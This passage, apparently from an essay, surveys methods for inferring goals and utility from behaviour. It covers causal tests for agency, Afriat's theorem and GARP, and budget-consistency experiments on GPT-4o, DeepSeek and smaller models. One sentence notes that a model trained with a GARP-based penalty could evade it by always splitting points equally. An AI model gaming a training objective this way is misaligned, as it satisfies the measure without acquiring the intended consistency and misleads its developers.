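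Recording the frame doesn't remove Broome's problem, because someone still has to decide what belongs in f. A wine's place at the top of a list presumably belongs there, but an apple's being the last one doesn't if politeness is a good reason to leave it. Recording still helps, because a later reader who disagrees can reclassify a feature only if the observer wrote it down.

### Changing what an action does

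So far the observer has only watched, but *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experiment. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it doesn't grow if someone widens the pipe. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit will change that price when it learns that its customers have become more price-sensitive.

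The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse moves left or right, but the floor is icy, so with probability 0.25 it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Moving right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and moving left gets it with probability 0.3.

1. List the variables (the mouse's move, its final position, and whether it gets the cheese) and the rule by which each depends on its causes.
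2. Change one rule, such as how often the mouse slips. Keep the rest of the environment fixed and give the mouse enough trials to adapt.
3. See whether the mouse moves differently. If it now slips three times in four, moving right gets the cheese with a probability of only 0.3, and a mouse that wants cheese should start moving left.
4. Disconnect the move from everything it affects and repeat the change. If the mouse's behaviour still responds, it isn't responding for the sake of the effects, and the move doesn't count as a decision aimed at them.
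5. Disconnect the cheese from the mouse's position and change the ice again. If the mouse no longer responds, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese.

If the results come out this way, the move is a decision and its goal is the cheese. By the same test, a stone's fall is not a decision, because changing the consequences of falling will not lead the stone to fall differently for the sake of those consequences.

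A thermostat alone fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency. If the heater it controls were replaced with a cooler, it would still switch the machine on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired the thermostat differently, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

They reach the same verdict about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. Suppose such a program has learned to press "right" to reach a goal, and an experimenter then swaps the controls. If training has ended and the program's parameters are fixed, it will generally keep pressing "right". If training resumes, it will learn to press "left". The agent is therefore the training process, and usually not the program it produces. A program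 that can detect within a single session that its actions have new effects, and adjust, could still count as an agent without retraining.

The experiment only works if experimenters can change how the world responds to an action and the system can learn of the change, through repeated trials or by being told. People are convenient subjects because experimenters can tell them. Kenton and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, measuring how the mouse has adapted would take infinitely many trials. Their proof that the method recovers the correct diagram also assumes that any agents in the system maximise expected utility in every situation the experimenter creates. Under weaker conditions the method still finds decisions but may also report some that aren't there. So the method can help locate decisions and what they aim at, but someone who relies on the proof can't cite the result as evidence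 that the system maximises utility.

Whether something counts as a decision also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer's readings are correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision aimed at correct readings. If the model omits the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. If it omits the readings instead, the blueprint is a decision aimed at producing that thermometer. They regard none of these results as a mistake. The method does make a mistake when a human and a robot share a single goal, because it assigns all their decisions to one agent.

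### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Two other approaches don't require changing the consequences. Both use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that it is reasonable to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict it.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. One treats the system as a device that maps inputs directly to outputs. The other treats it as an agent that pursues a goal, with occasional errors. They give each a prior probability of one half and update on the observed behaviour using Bayes' rule. "It wants to reach the ground" is a poor explanation of a thrown stone because it leaves the stone's parabolic path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's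 Go-playing system, looks much more like an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than a full mechanical description, which would list an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights.

The all-purpose utility function for the stone does badly here, at least when longer descriptions get lower prior probabilities. In one version, each extra bit of description halves the prior, so a utility function that has to list everything the stone does gets no higher a prior than the list itself. However, in a variant that also penalises slow computations, Orseau and colleagues found that nearly everything might look like an agent. They suggested squaring the prior weight on each utility function to compensate.

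A calculation with their formulas shows how much such details matter. In their simulated world, a triangle moves in four directions among four coloured balloons. Suppose it is already heading towards the red balloon and moves ten more squares straight towards it, through empty squares and away from the other three balloons. Under the agent hypothesis, these moves have a probability of about 1/44, which is the 1/4 chance that the red balloon is the goal multiplied by 1/11 from averaging over all possible error rates. Under the device hypothesis, their probability is 6/1,716, or about 1/286. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 87%.

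That seems high for something moving in a straight line, since a device could also keep moving in one direction. The difference arises because the agent has a single error rate, while the device has a separate unknown probability for each of the four directions. If the device instead had one most likely direction and a single error rate, the moves would also have a probability of about 1/44 under that hypothesis, and the result would be 50%.

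Kenton and colleagues also object that describing a system by a goal saves nothing if the system makes only one yes-or-no choice, because its behaviour can already be described about as briefly as possible. They add that because the test depends only on what a system actually does, it could classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. AlphaGo's network, with its weights fixed, looks like an agent to Orseau and colleagues, but it would presumably keep playing for more territory if someone changed the rules of Go so that the player with less won, and so it would fail the causal test.

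MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. They start with a utility function and find the most random behaviour that achieves each attainable level of expected utility. They score each of these behaviours by the average log probability it gives to what the system actually does, then subtract the score of a purely random prediction from the best score. In their simplest example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or right, and both are equally likely. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction scores −0.50 and a coin toss scores −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

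The score doesn't depend on the free choice of zero and unit for utility, so doubling every utility leaves it unchanged. A system scores 0 for any utility function that its actions can't affect. Surprisingly, a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because MacDermott and colleagues measure how unlikely it is that the mouse's success or failure is an accident. They note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

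Someone still has to say what the goal might be about before the measure can be used. Suppose the mouse always goes left. It gets the cheese half the time, and no prediction based on wanting cheese does better than chance, so its score for cheese is 0. Its score for being on the left is 0.69. When researchers don't know the goal, they can search a whole class of utility functions for the best predictor, but if the class includes the function that rewards whatever the mouse does, any mouse that behaves deterministically gets the maximum score.

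*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, applies the idea to language models. The researchers estimate a model's abilities from subtasks, then check how fully it uses them on a larger task. Most of the models they tested did not use their abilities fully. The researchers state the goal in the prompt, so the test measures how far a model pursues an assigned goal, not whether it has goals of its own.

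### A language model that answers "A"

Suppose a researcher describes two outcomes to a language model, labels them A and B, asks which is better, and gets the reply "A". Several events could count as the decision. The network first computes a probability for each next token (a word or piece of a word), perhaps 0.7 for "A" and 0.3 for "B". Separate software then picks one token at random using these probabilities. Some models write out a chain of reasoning before the answer. A model with tools, such as a program that sends emails or edits files, may later take an action that bears on the same question.

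| Possible decision | Options to list | Change needed for the causal test |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Every way of dividing probability among the tokens | Attach a consequence to the division itself, such as a reward for 60/40 |
| Sampled letter | "A", "B" and any other possible reply | Swap what the two letters bring about, and tell the model |
| Answer after reasoning | Each answer, or each whole text that ends in an answer | Make the same swap, and record the reasoning as a separate variable |
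| Action with a tool | Every command the model could give, and giving none | Swap what two commands do, and let the model see the results |

Token probabilities are an odd candidate for the decision. If the network were choosing how to divide the probability between two outcomes, and strictly preferred outcome A, it would maximise expected utility by putting all the probability on "A". A 70/30 split would be optimal only if the two outcomes were equally good. So researchers who read 0.7 as a fairly strong preference must be treating the split as something other than the network's choice.

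The sampled letter depends partly on software outside the network. Most systems have a setting called temperature, which makes the probabilities more or less extreme before sampling. Reducing it from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, turning 70/30 into about 84/16. If the letter brings about the outcome, and outcome A keeps its label, MacDermott and colleagues' measure for a goal of getting A rises from 0.08 to 0.26 even though the network hasn't changed. So if the letter is the decision, the decision comes from both the network and the sampling software.

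A single reply of "A" is also almost no evidence of whether there is a goal. Orseau and colleagues' test requires a sequence of behaviour, and it compares a set of candidate goals with candidate mechanical rules as explanations for that sequence. MacDermott and colleagues' measure requires the reply's probability across varying situations. The obvious way to vary the situation is to swap the outcomes' labels. A model that answers "A" 70% of the time whichever outcome has that label is like the mouse that always goes left, and it scores 0 for either outcome.

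Swapping the labels isn't enough for Kenton and colleagues' test, though. In a typical questionnaire, the letter goes into a data file and neither outcome follows, so there are no consequences to change. The researcher would have to make each answer produce an outcome, tell the model, and then change which answer produces which outcome. Since the network's weights usually stay fixed, the model can adapt only through what it reads in the prompt, unless someone retrains it. The check in which the move has no effects is particularly useful here, and the researcher could run it by telling the model that a coin toss will settle the outcome whatever it answers. If the model still picks the same outcome as reliably as before, its answers may express a judgement about which outcome is better, but they aren't decisions aimed at producing it.

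Written reasoning raises the same problem as the thermometer. Suppose that when the researcher swaps the consequences, the reasoning changes and the final letter follows from it. In a model with both variables, the reasoning is the decision and the letter is one of its effects, like the thermometer built from the blueprint. If the researcher records only the letter, the letter becomes the decision, and the options shrink from a vast number of possible texts to two letters.

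An action with a tool fits the causal test best, because the model may be able to observe its effects. If an experimenter swaps the commands for archiving and deleting a file, a model that reads the results can notice and change its commands within the session. The model's options are harder to establish than in the questionnaire. It could have used another command, asked a question or done nothing, and it may not have known about some of the available commands. If the model took a delete command to be an archive command, recording that it "chose to delete the file" attributes to it a choice it did not make.

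## What consistent choices establish about utility

Suppose an observer has established that every purchase a shopper made was a decision, that the shopper could have bought anything within the budget, and that the shopper would describe the goods as the record does. Whether some utility function fits the record is then a mathematical question, which Sydney Afriat answered in 1967.

### Afriat's theorem

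The record contains a finite number of purchases. At purchase t the buyer faces prices p_t and takes x_t, a bundle containing some quantity of each good. Write p_t·x for the cost of a bundle x at those prices. Economists then use four definitions:

- **Direct revealed preference:** x_t is directly revealed preferred to x_s if p_t·x_s ≤ p_t·x_t. The buyer could have afforded x_s but took x_t.
- **Strict direct revealed preference:** the same, but with p_t·x_s < p_t·x_t. The buyer could have had x_s and some money left over.
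- **Revealed preference:** x_t is revealed preferred to x_s if a chain of direct revealed preferences leads from x_t to x_s.
- **The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP):** if x_t is revealed preferred to x_s, then x_s is not strictly directly revealed preferred to x_t.

In *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024) call a utility function well-behaved if it is continuous and increasing, so that more is always better. A function fits the record if, at each purchase, the utility of the bundle the buyer chose was at least as high as that of any bundle that cost the same or less. By Afriat's theorem, a well-behaved utility function fits a finite record of purchases if and only if the record satisfies the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Without the requirement that more is better, a function that assigns 0 to every bundle would fit any record.

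Suppose an apple costs 1 and a pear 2, and a buyer spends 5 on one apple and two pears when two apples and one pear would have cost 4. The prices then swap, and the buyer spends 5 on two apples and one pear when the first bundle would have cost 4. Each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other, so GARP fails and no well-behaved utility function fits the choices.

Afriat also showed how to construct a function when one exists. GARP holds exactly when it is possible to find a utility level U_t and a positive number λ_t for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases,

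U_s ≤ U_t + λ_t (p_t·x_s − p_t·x_t).

The number λ_t is the rate at which extra money adds utility at purchase t. If x_s would have cost 3 more than x_t, its utility can be higher by at most 3λ_t. If it would have cost 3 less, its utility must be lower by at least 3λ_t. For the apples and pears, the inequalities are U_2 ≤ U_1 − λ_1 and U_1 ≤ U_2 − λ_2. Adding them gives λ_1 + λ_2 ≤ 0, which is impossible because both are positive.

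If the bundles are swapped, the buyer takes two apples and one pear when apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, spending 4. When the prices are reversed, the buyer takes one apple and two pears, again spending 4. The other bundle would have cost 5 each time, so the buyer couldn't afford it. The record satisfies GARP only because the buyer never had a choice between the two bundles.

The inequalities are now U_2 ≤ U_1 + λ_1 and U_1 ≤ U_2 + λ_2, which have many solutions. Each solution gives a utility function over all bundles: work out U_t + λ_t (p_t·x − p_t·x_t) for each purchase t, and take the lowest result as the utility of x. For a apples and b pears, three of the possible functions are:

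| Utility function | Two apples, one pear | One apple, two pears |
|---|---|---|
| The smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b | 4 | 4 |
| The smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b + 1 | 4 | 5 |
| The smaller of a + 2b + 1 and 2a + b | 5 | 4 |

All three utility functions fit both purchases perfectly, but they rank the two bundles differently. So a record of purchases can satisfy GARP without identifying even how the consumer ranks the two bundles in it.

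Functions built in this way are also concave, so a mixture of two equally good bundles is never worse than either. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that if the record fits any utility function under which the buyer always wants something more, it also fits a concave one. A finite record of purchases within ordinary budgets therefore cannot show that a buyer dislikes mixtures, and a researcher who reports a concave utility function has assumed the concavity.

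With enough purchases, GARP restricts what the buyer can do next. The earlier buyer chose 20 units of the first good and 12 of the second. When the first price doubled and income was 140, the buyer could choose any amount of the first good from 0 to 20 without violating GARP. A modeller who assumes utility is x^0.4 y^0.6 predicts exactly 14.

### How hard the test is to pass

Passing a consistency test is evidence of maximisation only if a buyer who wasn't maximising would probably have failed. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed a benchmark based on Becker's random households. The researcher simulates buyers who choose at random from the same budgets, and the share who fail measures the power of the test.

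The apples-and-pears test has low power. A random buyer is equally likely to spend any share of their income on apples, from none to all. The first purchase is still affordable after the prices swap only if the buyer spent no more than a third of their income on apples, whose price has doubled. Likewise, the second purchase is affordable at the original prices only if they spent no more than a third on pears. The buyer violates GARP only if both happen, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Random buyers therefore pass eight times in nine. If we initially thought a buyer equally likely to be a maximiser or random, a pass would raise the probability that they are a maximiser from 50% to about 53%.

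The test becomes easier to pass with more goods, even though the buyer has more trade-offs to keep consistent. Suppose half the goods double in price between two purchases, the rest fall by half, and the buyer divides the same income at random among all of them each time. With two goods, the buyer fails the test 11% of the time, as before. The failure rate is 7% with four goods, 2% with ten, and 0.4% with twenty.

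Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that this is general. For any fixed number of purchases, the share of possible behaviour that satisfies GARP approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. They assume that price ratios stay within fixed limits and that relative prices keep varying across goods. Any cycle that violates GARP must then include a bundle that the buyer could have afforded at prices that were higher on average than the ones they paid. This requires the buyer to have spent heavily on goods that were relatively cheap at those other prices, which someone who spreads money at random over many goods rarely does. In simulations based on supermarket data, they find that the effect is large. They also find that changing a study's design can slow the test's loss of power but not prevent it.

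More purchases make the test harder because more pairs and longer chains of choices could conflict. In an experiment by David Ahn and colleagues, 154 people each made 50 choices among three goods. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) calculate in *GARP-EFM* that only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP, so passing in that experiment is much more informative than passing with apples and pears.

A test that nearly all random buyers fail may still have no power against other alternatives. For example, the buyer with the 40% spending habit always passes. Animals can do well too. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that worms choose food as if they were maximising utility. The paper distinguishes this "technical rationality", which is only consistency of choice, from logical reasoning about what to choose, and points out that neither requires the other.

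### Measuring how badly a record fails

Since most people fail GARP over a long series of choices, researchers usually report a score as well as a pass or fail. The most common score is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) defines it using a number e between 0 and 1. A bundle counts as affordable at purchase t only if it cost no more than e times what the buyer spent. Lowering e removes comparisons and makes GARP easier to satisfy. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which the record passes.

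In the failing apples-and-pears record, the buyer spent 5 each time and the rejected bundle cost 4. If e is above 4/5, both strict comparisons remain and the record fails. At e = 4/5 neither is strict, so the record passes and the index is 0.8. This is often read as the buyer wasting up to 20% of their budget, though their tastes may instead have changed between the purchases, in which case they wasted nothing. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) cites a proof by Matthew Polisson and John Quah that, under mild conditions, observed purchases cannot distinguish the two explanations. The efficiency index therefore measures the size of an inconsistency but does not identify its cause.

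The index can also equal 1 when a record violates GARP, as it does for the buyer who switched from 20 and 12 to 25 and 8. The first bundle would have cost exactly the 140 that this buyer spent the second time, so any e below 1 removes that comparison and breaks the cycle.

A better formula could not fix this flaw. If the buyer had first bought 20.1 units of the first good and 11.96 of the second, that bundle would have cost 140.2 at the new prices, just over budget, and the record would have passed. It would also have passed if the buyer had first bought 20.01 units of the first good, or 20.001, and spent the rest of the money on the second. An index that gives a perfect score only to records that pass must therefore worsen suddenly at exactly 20, and an index that changes smoothly must give the failing record a perfect score. Chen, Lanier and Quah prove that no index can avoid both problems.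 Afriat's index changes smoothly, as do three others they study. They add that when any of these four gives a perfect score, an arbitrarily small change in the purchases would make the record satisfy GARP. The Houtman–Maks index, which counts how many purchases a researcher must discard for the rest to pass, gives a perfect score only to records that pass, but it jumps. Andrews shows that experimenters can avoid the problem with probability one by drawing prices at random from a continuous range, provided each choice depends only on that task's prices and income.

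When no utility function fits the choices exactly, there may also be no best-fitting function to report. For the record with 20 and 12 followed by 25 and 8, some well-behaved functions come arbitrarily close to a perfect fit on Afriat's measure, but none reaches it. Researchers can get a best-fitting function by considering a narrower class, such as functions with a particular formula, but the existence of a single answer then depends partly on their choice of class.

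Chen, Lanier and Quah suggest a weaker conclusion that does not require choosing a single utility function. One bundle is robustly preferred to another if, for some standard of fit, every well-behaved function that meets the standard ranks the first bundle at least as high as the second. They apply this to American households' supermarket purchases, asking how much more of other drinks would compensate a household for a 25% cut in soda. Three indices give broadly similar ranges. This is partial identification, and it seems a more honest way to judge welfare than using a point estimate from one arbitrarily chosen function.

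### Knowing the whole demand function

Suppose now that the observer knows what the buyer would choose at every combination of prices and income. Economists call this a demand function, and recovering utility from it the integrability problem. Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa gave general conditions for a solution in 1971. The buyer must spend all their income and buy the same bundle if all prices and income double. The other conditions apply when a price changes and income changes by just enough to keep the buyer equally well off. The effect of the first good's price on purchases of the second must then equal the effect of the second good's price on purchases of the first, and a rise in a good's price must never increase purchases of it.

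The buyer who always spends 40% of income on the first good and 60% on the second shows how the recovery works. Let m be the income needed to keep this buyer equally well off as prices change. When the first price rises slightly, m must rise by the price increase times the quantity bought. Since the buyer spends 40% of m on that good, a small rise of 1% in its price increases m by about 0.4%. A similar rise in the second price increases m by about 0.6%. The only formula that does this for all price changes is

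m = k × p_1^0.4 × p_2^0.6,

where k is a constant for each level of well-being. The condition on the effects of the two prices ensures that the result doesn't depend on which price changes first. (With only two goods, it follows from the first two conditions.) If the first price doubles, a buyer with an income of 100 needs 100 × 2^0.4, or about 132, to be as well off as before. The single purchase of 20 and 12 could only have told the observer that 140 would be enough.

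From m the observer can work out which bundles are at least as good as any given one, and this ranking matches that of x^0.4 y^0.6. The demand function does not determine how much better one bundle is than another. Under x^0.4 y^0.6, doubling the buyer's income from 100 to 200 adds half as much utility as doubling it again to 400, while under the logarithm of that function both doublings add the same amount. The two functions predict identical purchases at all prices and incomes, as does any other increasing transformation. The complete demand function therefore identifies an ordinal utility function at best. The figure of 132 also depends on the assumption that the buyer is maximising something, because a buyer who spends 40% of income on x from habit need not be equally well off.

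### Budget experiments on language models

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of test on GPT-3.5-Turbo, the language model then behind ChatGPT. They asked it to divide 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices, in four domains: two risky assets, money now or in a month, money for the model or for someone else, and meat or tomatoes. They repeated the test 100 times in each domain, for 10,000 choices in total. The average efficiency index was above 0.997 in every domain, according to Andrews, and higher than for a comparison group drawn from 347 Americans.

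The consistency scores fell significantly when the prompt stated prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of the main version's "1 point = X units". The available bundles were identical, so a chooser with settled preferences over them had no reason to become less consistent. The scores also fell when the model had to pick one of 11 listed bundles.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and social tasks with four newer models. Each model again made 25 choices, and the researchers repeated this 100 times for each condition. In the baseline, they asked for one choice at a time and kept the earlier answers in the conversation. They then tried putting all 25 tasks in one prompt, and separately tried offering 21 listed options for each task. The average efficiency indices were:

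| Model and domain | Baseline | All tasks in one prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o, social | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3, risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, social | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, social | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
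| Qwen2.5-7B, social | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

Comparable experiments with people give average scores of 0.881 to 0.980 for risk and 0.860 to 0.967 for social choices. The two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, score above these averages in the baseline, and their scores hardly change when the prompt does. Scores for the two smaller models, Llama and Qwen, can fall by more than 0.2 when the prompt changes, far more than the difference between any two models in the baseline. A score for either is therefore nearly uninformative without the prompt format. Newer models have since replaced all four, so we can't tell from these figures how consistent current systems are.

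The evidence on assigned roles is mixed. Wang and colleagues told the models to answer as people of various ages, sexes, ethnicities, education levels and occupations, and found no significant effect on the index. Andrews describes a 2025 study by S. Wen in which roles such as "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. He also describes work in which Avner Seror extends GARP tests to moral choices and finds differences between models.

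A stable index doesn't imply stable preferences. In games about sharing money and taking risks, Wang and colleagues found that assigned roles significantly changed the models' choices in 36% of comparisons, and switching to multiple choice did so in 55%. These tasks differ from the budget tasks, but the results suggest that a model could remain consistent within each role while a different utility function fits each one.

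Wang and colleagues checked the power of their test by simulating agents who chose at random, and these agents scored significantly lower than all four models in both domains. But simple rules would have scored much higher. A model that ignored prices and always put 50 points on each good would score a perfect 1, since its choices maximise x^0.5 y^0.5. In the risk task, the experimenters pay out from one of two accounts, each with a probability of one half. A model that always put everything in the first account, even when the second paid more per point, would also satisfy GARP. Most people would call that a mistake, but GARP doesn't require the model to treat two equally likely accounts alike.

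A high score in the risk domain is therefore not evidence that a model maximises expected utility, and a researcher would need such evidence to measure the gaps between the model's utilities. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a stricter test in 2015 for whether such choices fit some set of beliefs together with a concave utility function for money. Andrews reports that nobody appears to have applied it to language models.

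### Training a model to be consistent

Andrews proposes using GARP in training as well as in testing. A developer would generate budget problems, collect the model's choices, and penalise the model by 1 minus its efficiency index. No human would need to say which choices were right. He also suggests describing the same problem in several ways, so that the penalty covers inconsistency caused by wording. The paper contains no training experiment, and Andrews says consistency is not enough for good behaviour, because a model could consistently pursue terrible aims. A model could also presumably avoid the whole penalty by learning to split its points equally every time.

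Aguiar and Kashaev doubt that the penalty is a good idea because it might interfere with training in unexpected ways and someone has to decide how heavily to weight it. They also cite evidence that the efficiency index depends strongly on the design of the test. Instead, they use GARP to create training data: 50,000 artificial buyers whose choices are perfectly consistent. They train Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts numerical series and isn't a language model, further on this data. The extra training reduces its error in predicting the bundles later chosen by Ahn's 154 subjects. The error falls by 31% one choice ahead, and by 17–18% over the next 5, 10 or 15 choices. Most of those subjects failed GARP, so training on perfectly consistent buyers can evidently help to predict imperfectly consistent ones.

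Aguiar and Kashaev use a program to generate the artificial buyers' choices. For each new set of prices, it divides the budget among three goods at random. If the resulting bundle would create a revealed-preference cycle with the earlier ones, the program discards it and draws another. The final record satisfies GARP, so by Afriat's theorem some well-behaved utility function fits it. Yet nobody gave the artificial buyer a utility function, and the program only checks for cycles, without ever comparing two bundles to see which is better.

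Consistency can also come from what researchers do with a model's answers. In *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs*, Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025) want an in-car assistant to choose sensibly among items, so they ask a language model about each pair in both orders and count conflicting answers as a tie. In one of their methods, an item gets a point for each item it beats and half a point for each tie, and the assistant chooses the item with the most points. Suppose the model picks tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea. Each drink beats one other, so all three get the same score and the assistant treats them as equally good. As long as every answer is valid, the final ranking is complete and transitive even if the answers are inconsistent. This is a reasonable way to build an assistant, but testing the assistant's choices for transitivity would reveal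 nothing about the language model.

If a developer trained a model until it satisfied GARP, a later pass on similar budgets would show that the training had worked. It would be almost no evidence about what the model valued before that training, since the developer would expect a pass whether or not the model had valued anything. The same doubt applies more weakly to models that nobody deliberately trained for consistency. Wang and colleagues remark that language models "may lack an intrinsic utility function" because training imposes rules on them from outside. Models' training text also presumably includes many economics exercises with consistent answers.

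One can reply that a preference produced by training is still a preference. People get many of their tastes from parents, schools and advertising, and would have few preferences left if learned ones didn't count. A child who has learned to enjoy sharing still enjoys it. Consistency is partly a learned skill in people too, and researchers have used Afriat's index to relate children's consistency to their mathematical ability.

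This reply seems right that where a preference came from doesn't decide whether a system has it now. But it doesn't show that a consistent record reflects a preference, and the random buyers show that a record can pass without one. If a model that learned to be consistent on grocery budgets now makes the same trade-offs when the prompt changes, and changes its choices when its actions have different effects, there is a fair case that it has acquired a preference about groceries. A developer who wanted to claim that the preference existed before training would also need choices recorded before then that favour the same trade-offs.

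## Separating utility from belief and from competence

In Shakespeare's play, Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead and drinks poison. Juliet is only asleep, so he could have waited and left with her. The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses the case as an objection to revealed preference. Romeo chose death because he preferred it to a life without Juliet, which he falsely believed was the alternative. He did not prefer death to a life with her.

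We can't infer Romeo's preferences from his choice even if we know that he was acting on a belief about whether Juliet was alive. Suppose life with her is worth 10 to him, death 0 and life without her −5. He drinks the poison if he thinks the chance that she is alive is below 1/3. But he would also drink it if life without her were worth only −1 and he thought the chance was below 1/11. His choice depends on both utility and belief, and on his being competent enough to choose the best option given his beliefs and desires.

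### What choices between lotteries measure

Beliefs cause the least trouble when the chooser knows all the probabilities. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers this case. It concerns a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries. The person's preferences between lotteries must be complete and transitive, and must meet two further conditions:

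- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** if B is at least as good as A, replacing A with B as a prize never makes a lottery worse.

A person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Any two such functions differ only in their zero and unit.

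Continuity implies that a person would accept some tiny chance of death for a small gain. Many people deny this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note. The evidence against independence is stronger. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) discusses two choices from experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Most people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000. Most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If the utility of receiving nothing is set to 0, the first preference requires u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000), and the second requires u(3,000) < 0.8 × u(4,000).

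No utility function for money can fit both choices. Koch and colleagues fit them by letting utility also depend on what the other option would have paid, so that someone who gambles and loses can regret the missed $3,000. This is like describing an apple as "the last apple", and it needs the same kind of justification.

Even when all four conditions hold, the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities depend on the decision to use expected utility. For the person who is indifferent between coffee and a 3/4 chance of tea, with water otherwise, expected utility puts water at 0, coffee at 3/4 and tea at 1. A second method puts them at 1, 8 and 16, and values a lottery by raising each prize's utility to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. The lottery is then worth 16^(3/4) × 1^(1/4) = 8, the same as coffee. The two methods rank all lotteries over these drinks the same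 way, because taking base-16 logarithms turns the second method's values into the first's. But the gap between water and coffee is three times the gap between coffee and tea on the expected-utility scale, and slightly smaller than it (7 against 8) on the other.

A similar ambiguity affects money. Suppose someone is indifferent between $40 for certain and a coin toss for $100 or nothing. On the expected-utility scale, $40 is halfway between $0 and $100. Perhaps the first $40 would do this person as much good as the next $60, or perhaps every dollar would do the same good and the person dislikes risk. The theorem doesn't exclude risk aversion, which can satisfy all four conditions, so the curve in the utility function combines it with the value of the money.

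Daniel Ellsberg's 1954 paper "Classic and Current Notions of 'Measurable Utility'" distinguishes two meanings of the phrase. Earlier economists had used it for the strength of a person's satisfaction, which they thought people could judge without gambling. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility is a number that predicts choices between gambles, and it need not measure satisfaction. Franz Alt had already shown in 1936 how to construct cardinal utility without lotteries, so a researcher could in principle measure utility both ways and see whether the results agree.

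### Unknown beliefs

Most choices don't come with stated probabilities, so an observer must infer beliefs and utilities from the same behaviour. Suppose a woman's weekend away will be either hot or cold, and she is indifferent between a ticket that pays $10 if it is hot and one that pays $10 if it is cold. She may think hot and cold weather equally likely and value the money equally in both, or she may think hot weather has a probability of 0.8 and value the money four times as much in the cold, when she will have to pay for heating.

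| What she believes and values | Ticket for hot weather | Ticket for cold weather |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances, money equally useful | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 |
| Heat more likely, money more useful in the cold | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 |

More tickets wouldn't help, because her choices identify only the product of probability and utility. The second row multiplies every utility in hot weather by 0.625 and every utility in cold weather by 2.5. Since 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5, every option has the same expected utility as before. Any other nonzero probabilities would also work with suitable multipliers.

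Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem nevertheless derives a unique probability function from preferences, along with a utility function unique up to its zero and unit. The preferences are over acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. One of Savage's conditions, State Neutrality, requires a person to rank outcomes the same way in every state. The woman can satisfy it on either account of her beliefs, because she always prefers more money to less. The theorem would give her a probability of 0.5 for each kind of weather.

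The theorem yields this answer because it is restricted to utility functions that give $10 the same number in both states. State Neutrality fixes the order of outcomes within each state, but no choice between tickets could show that $10 is worth as much in the heat as in the cold. If the woman thinks heat is four times as likely as cold, the probabilities derived from the theorem are not the ones she holds.

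Robert Aumann raised a more serious example in a letter to Savage in 1971. A man loves his wife, who faces an operation she has an even chance of surviving. He can bet on her survival or on a coin landing heads, for the same prize. He may well bet on her survival even though he thinks the two equally likely, because the money would mean little to him if she died. Savage admitted that the difficulty was real, but replied that one could describe outcomes fully enough that their value no longer depended on which event occurred, even if this meant considering acts that nobody could perform.

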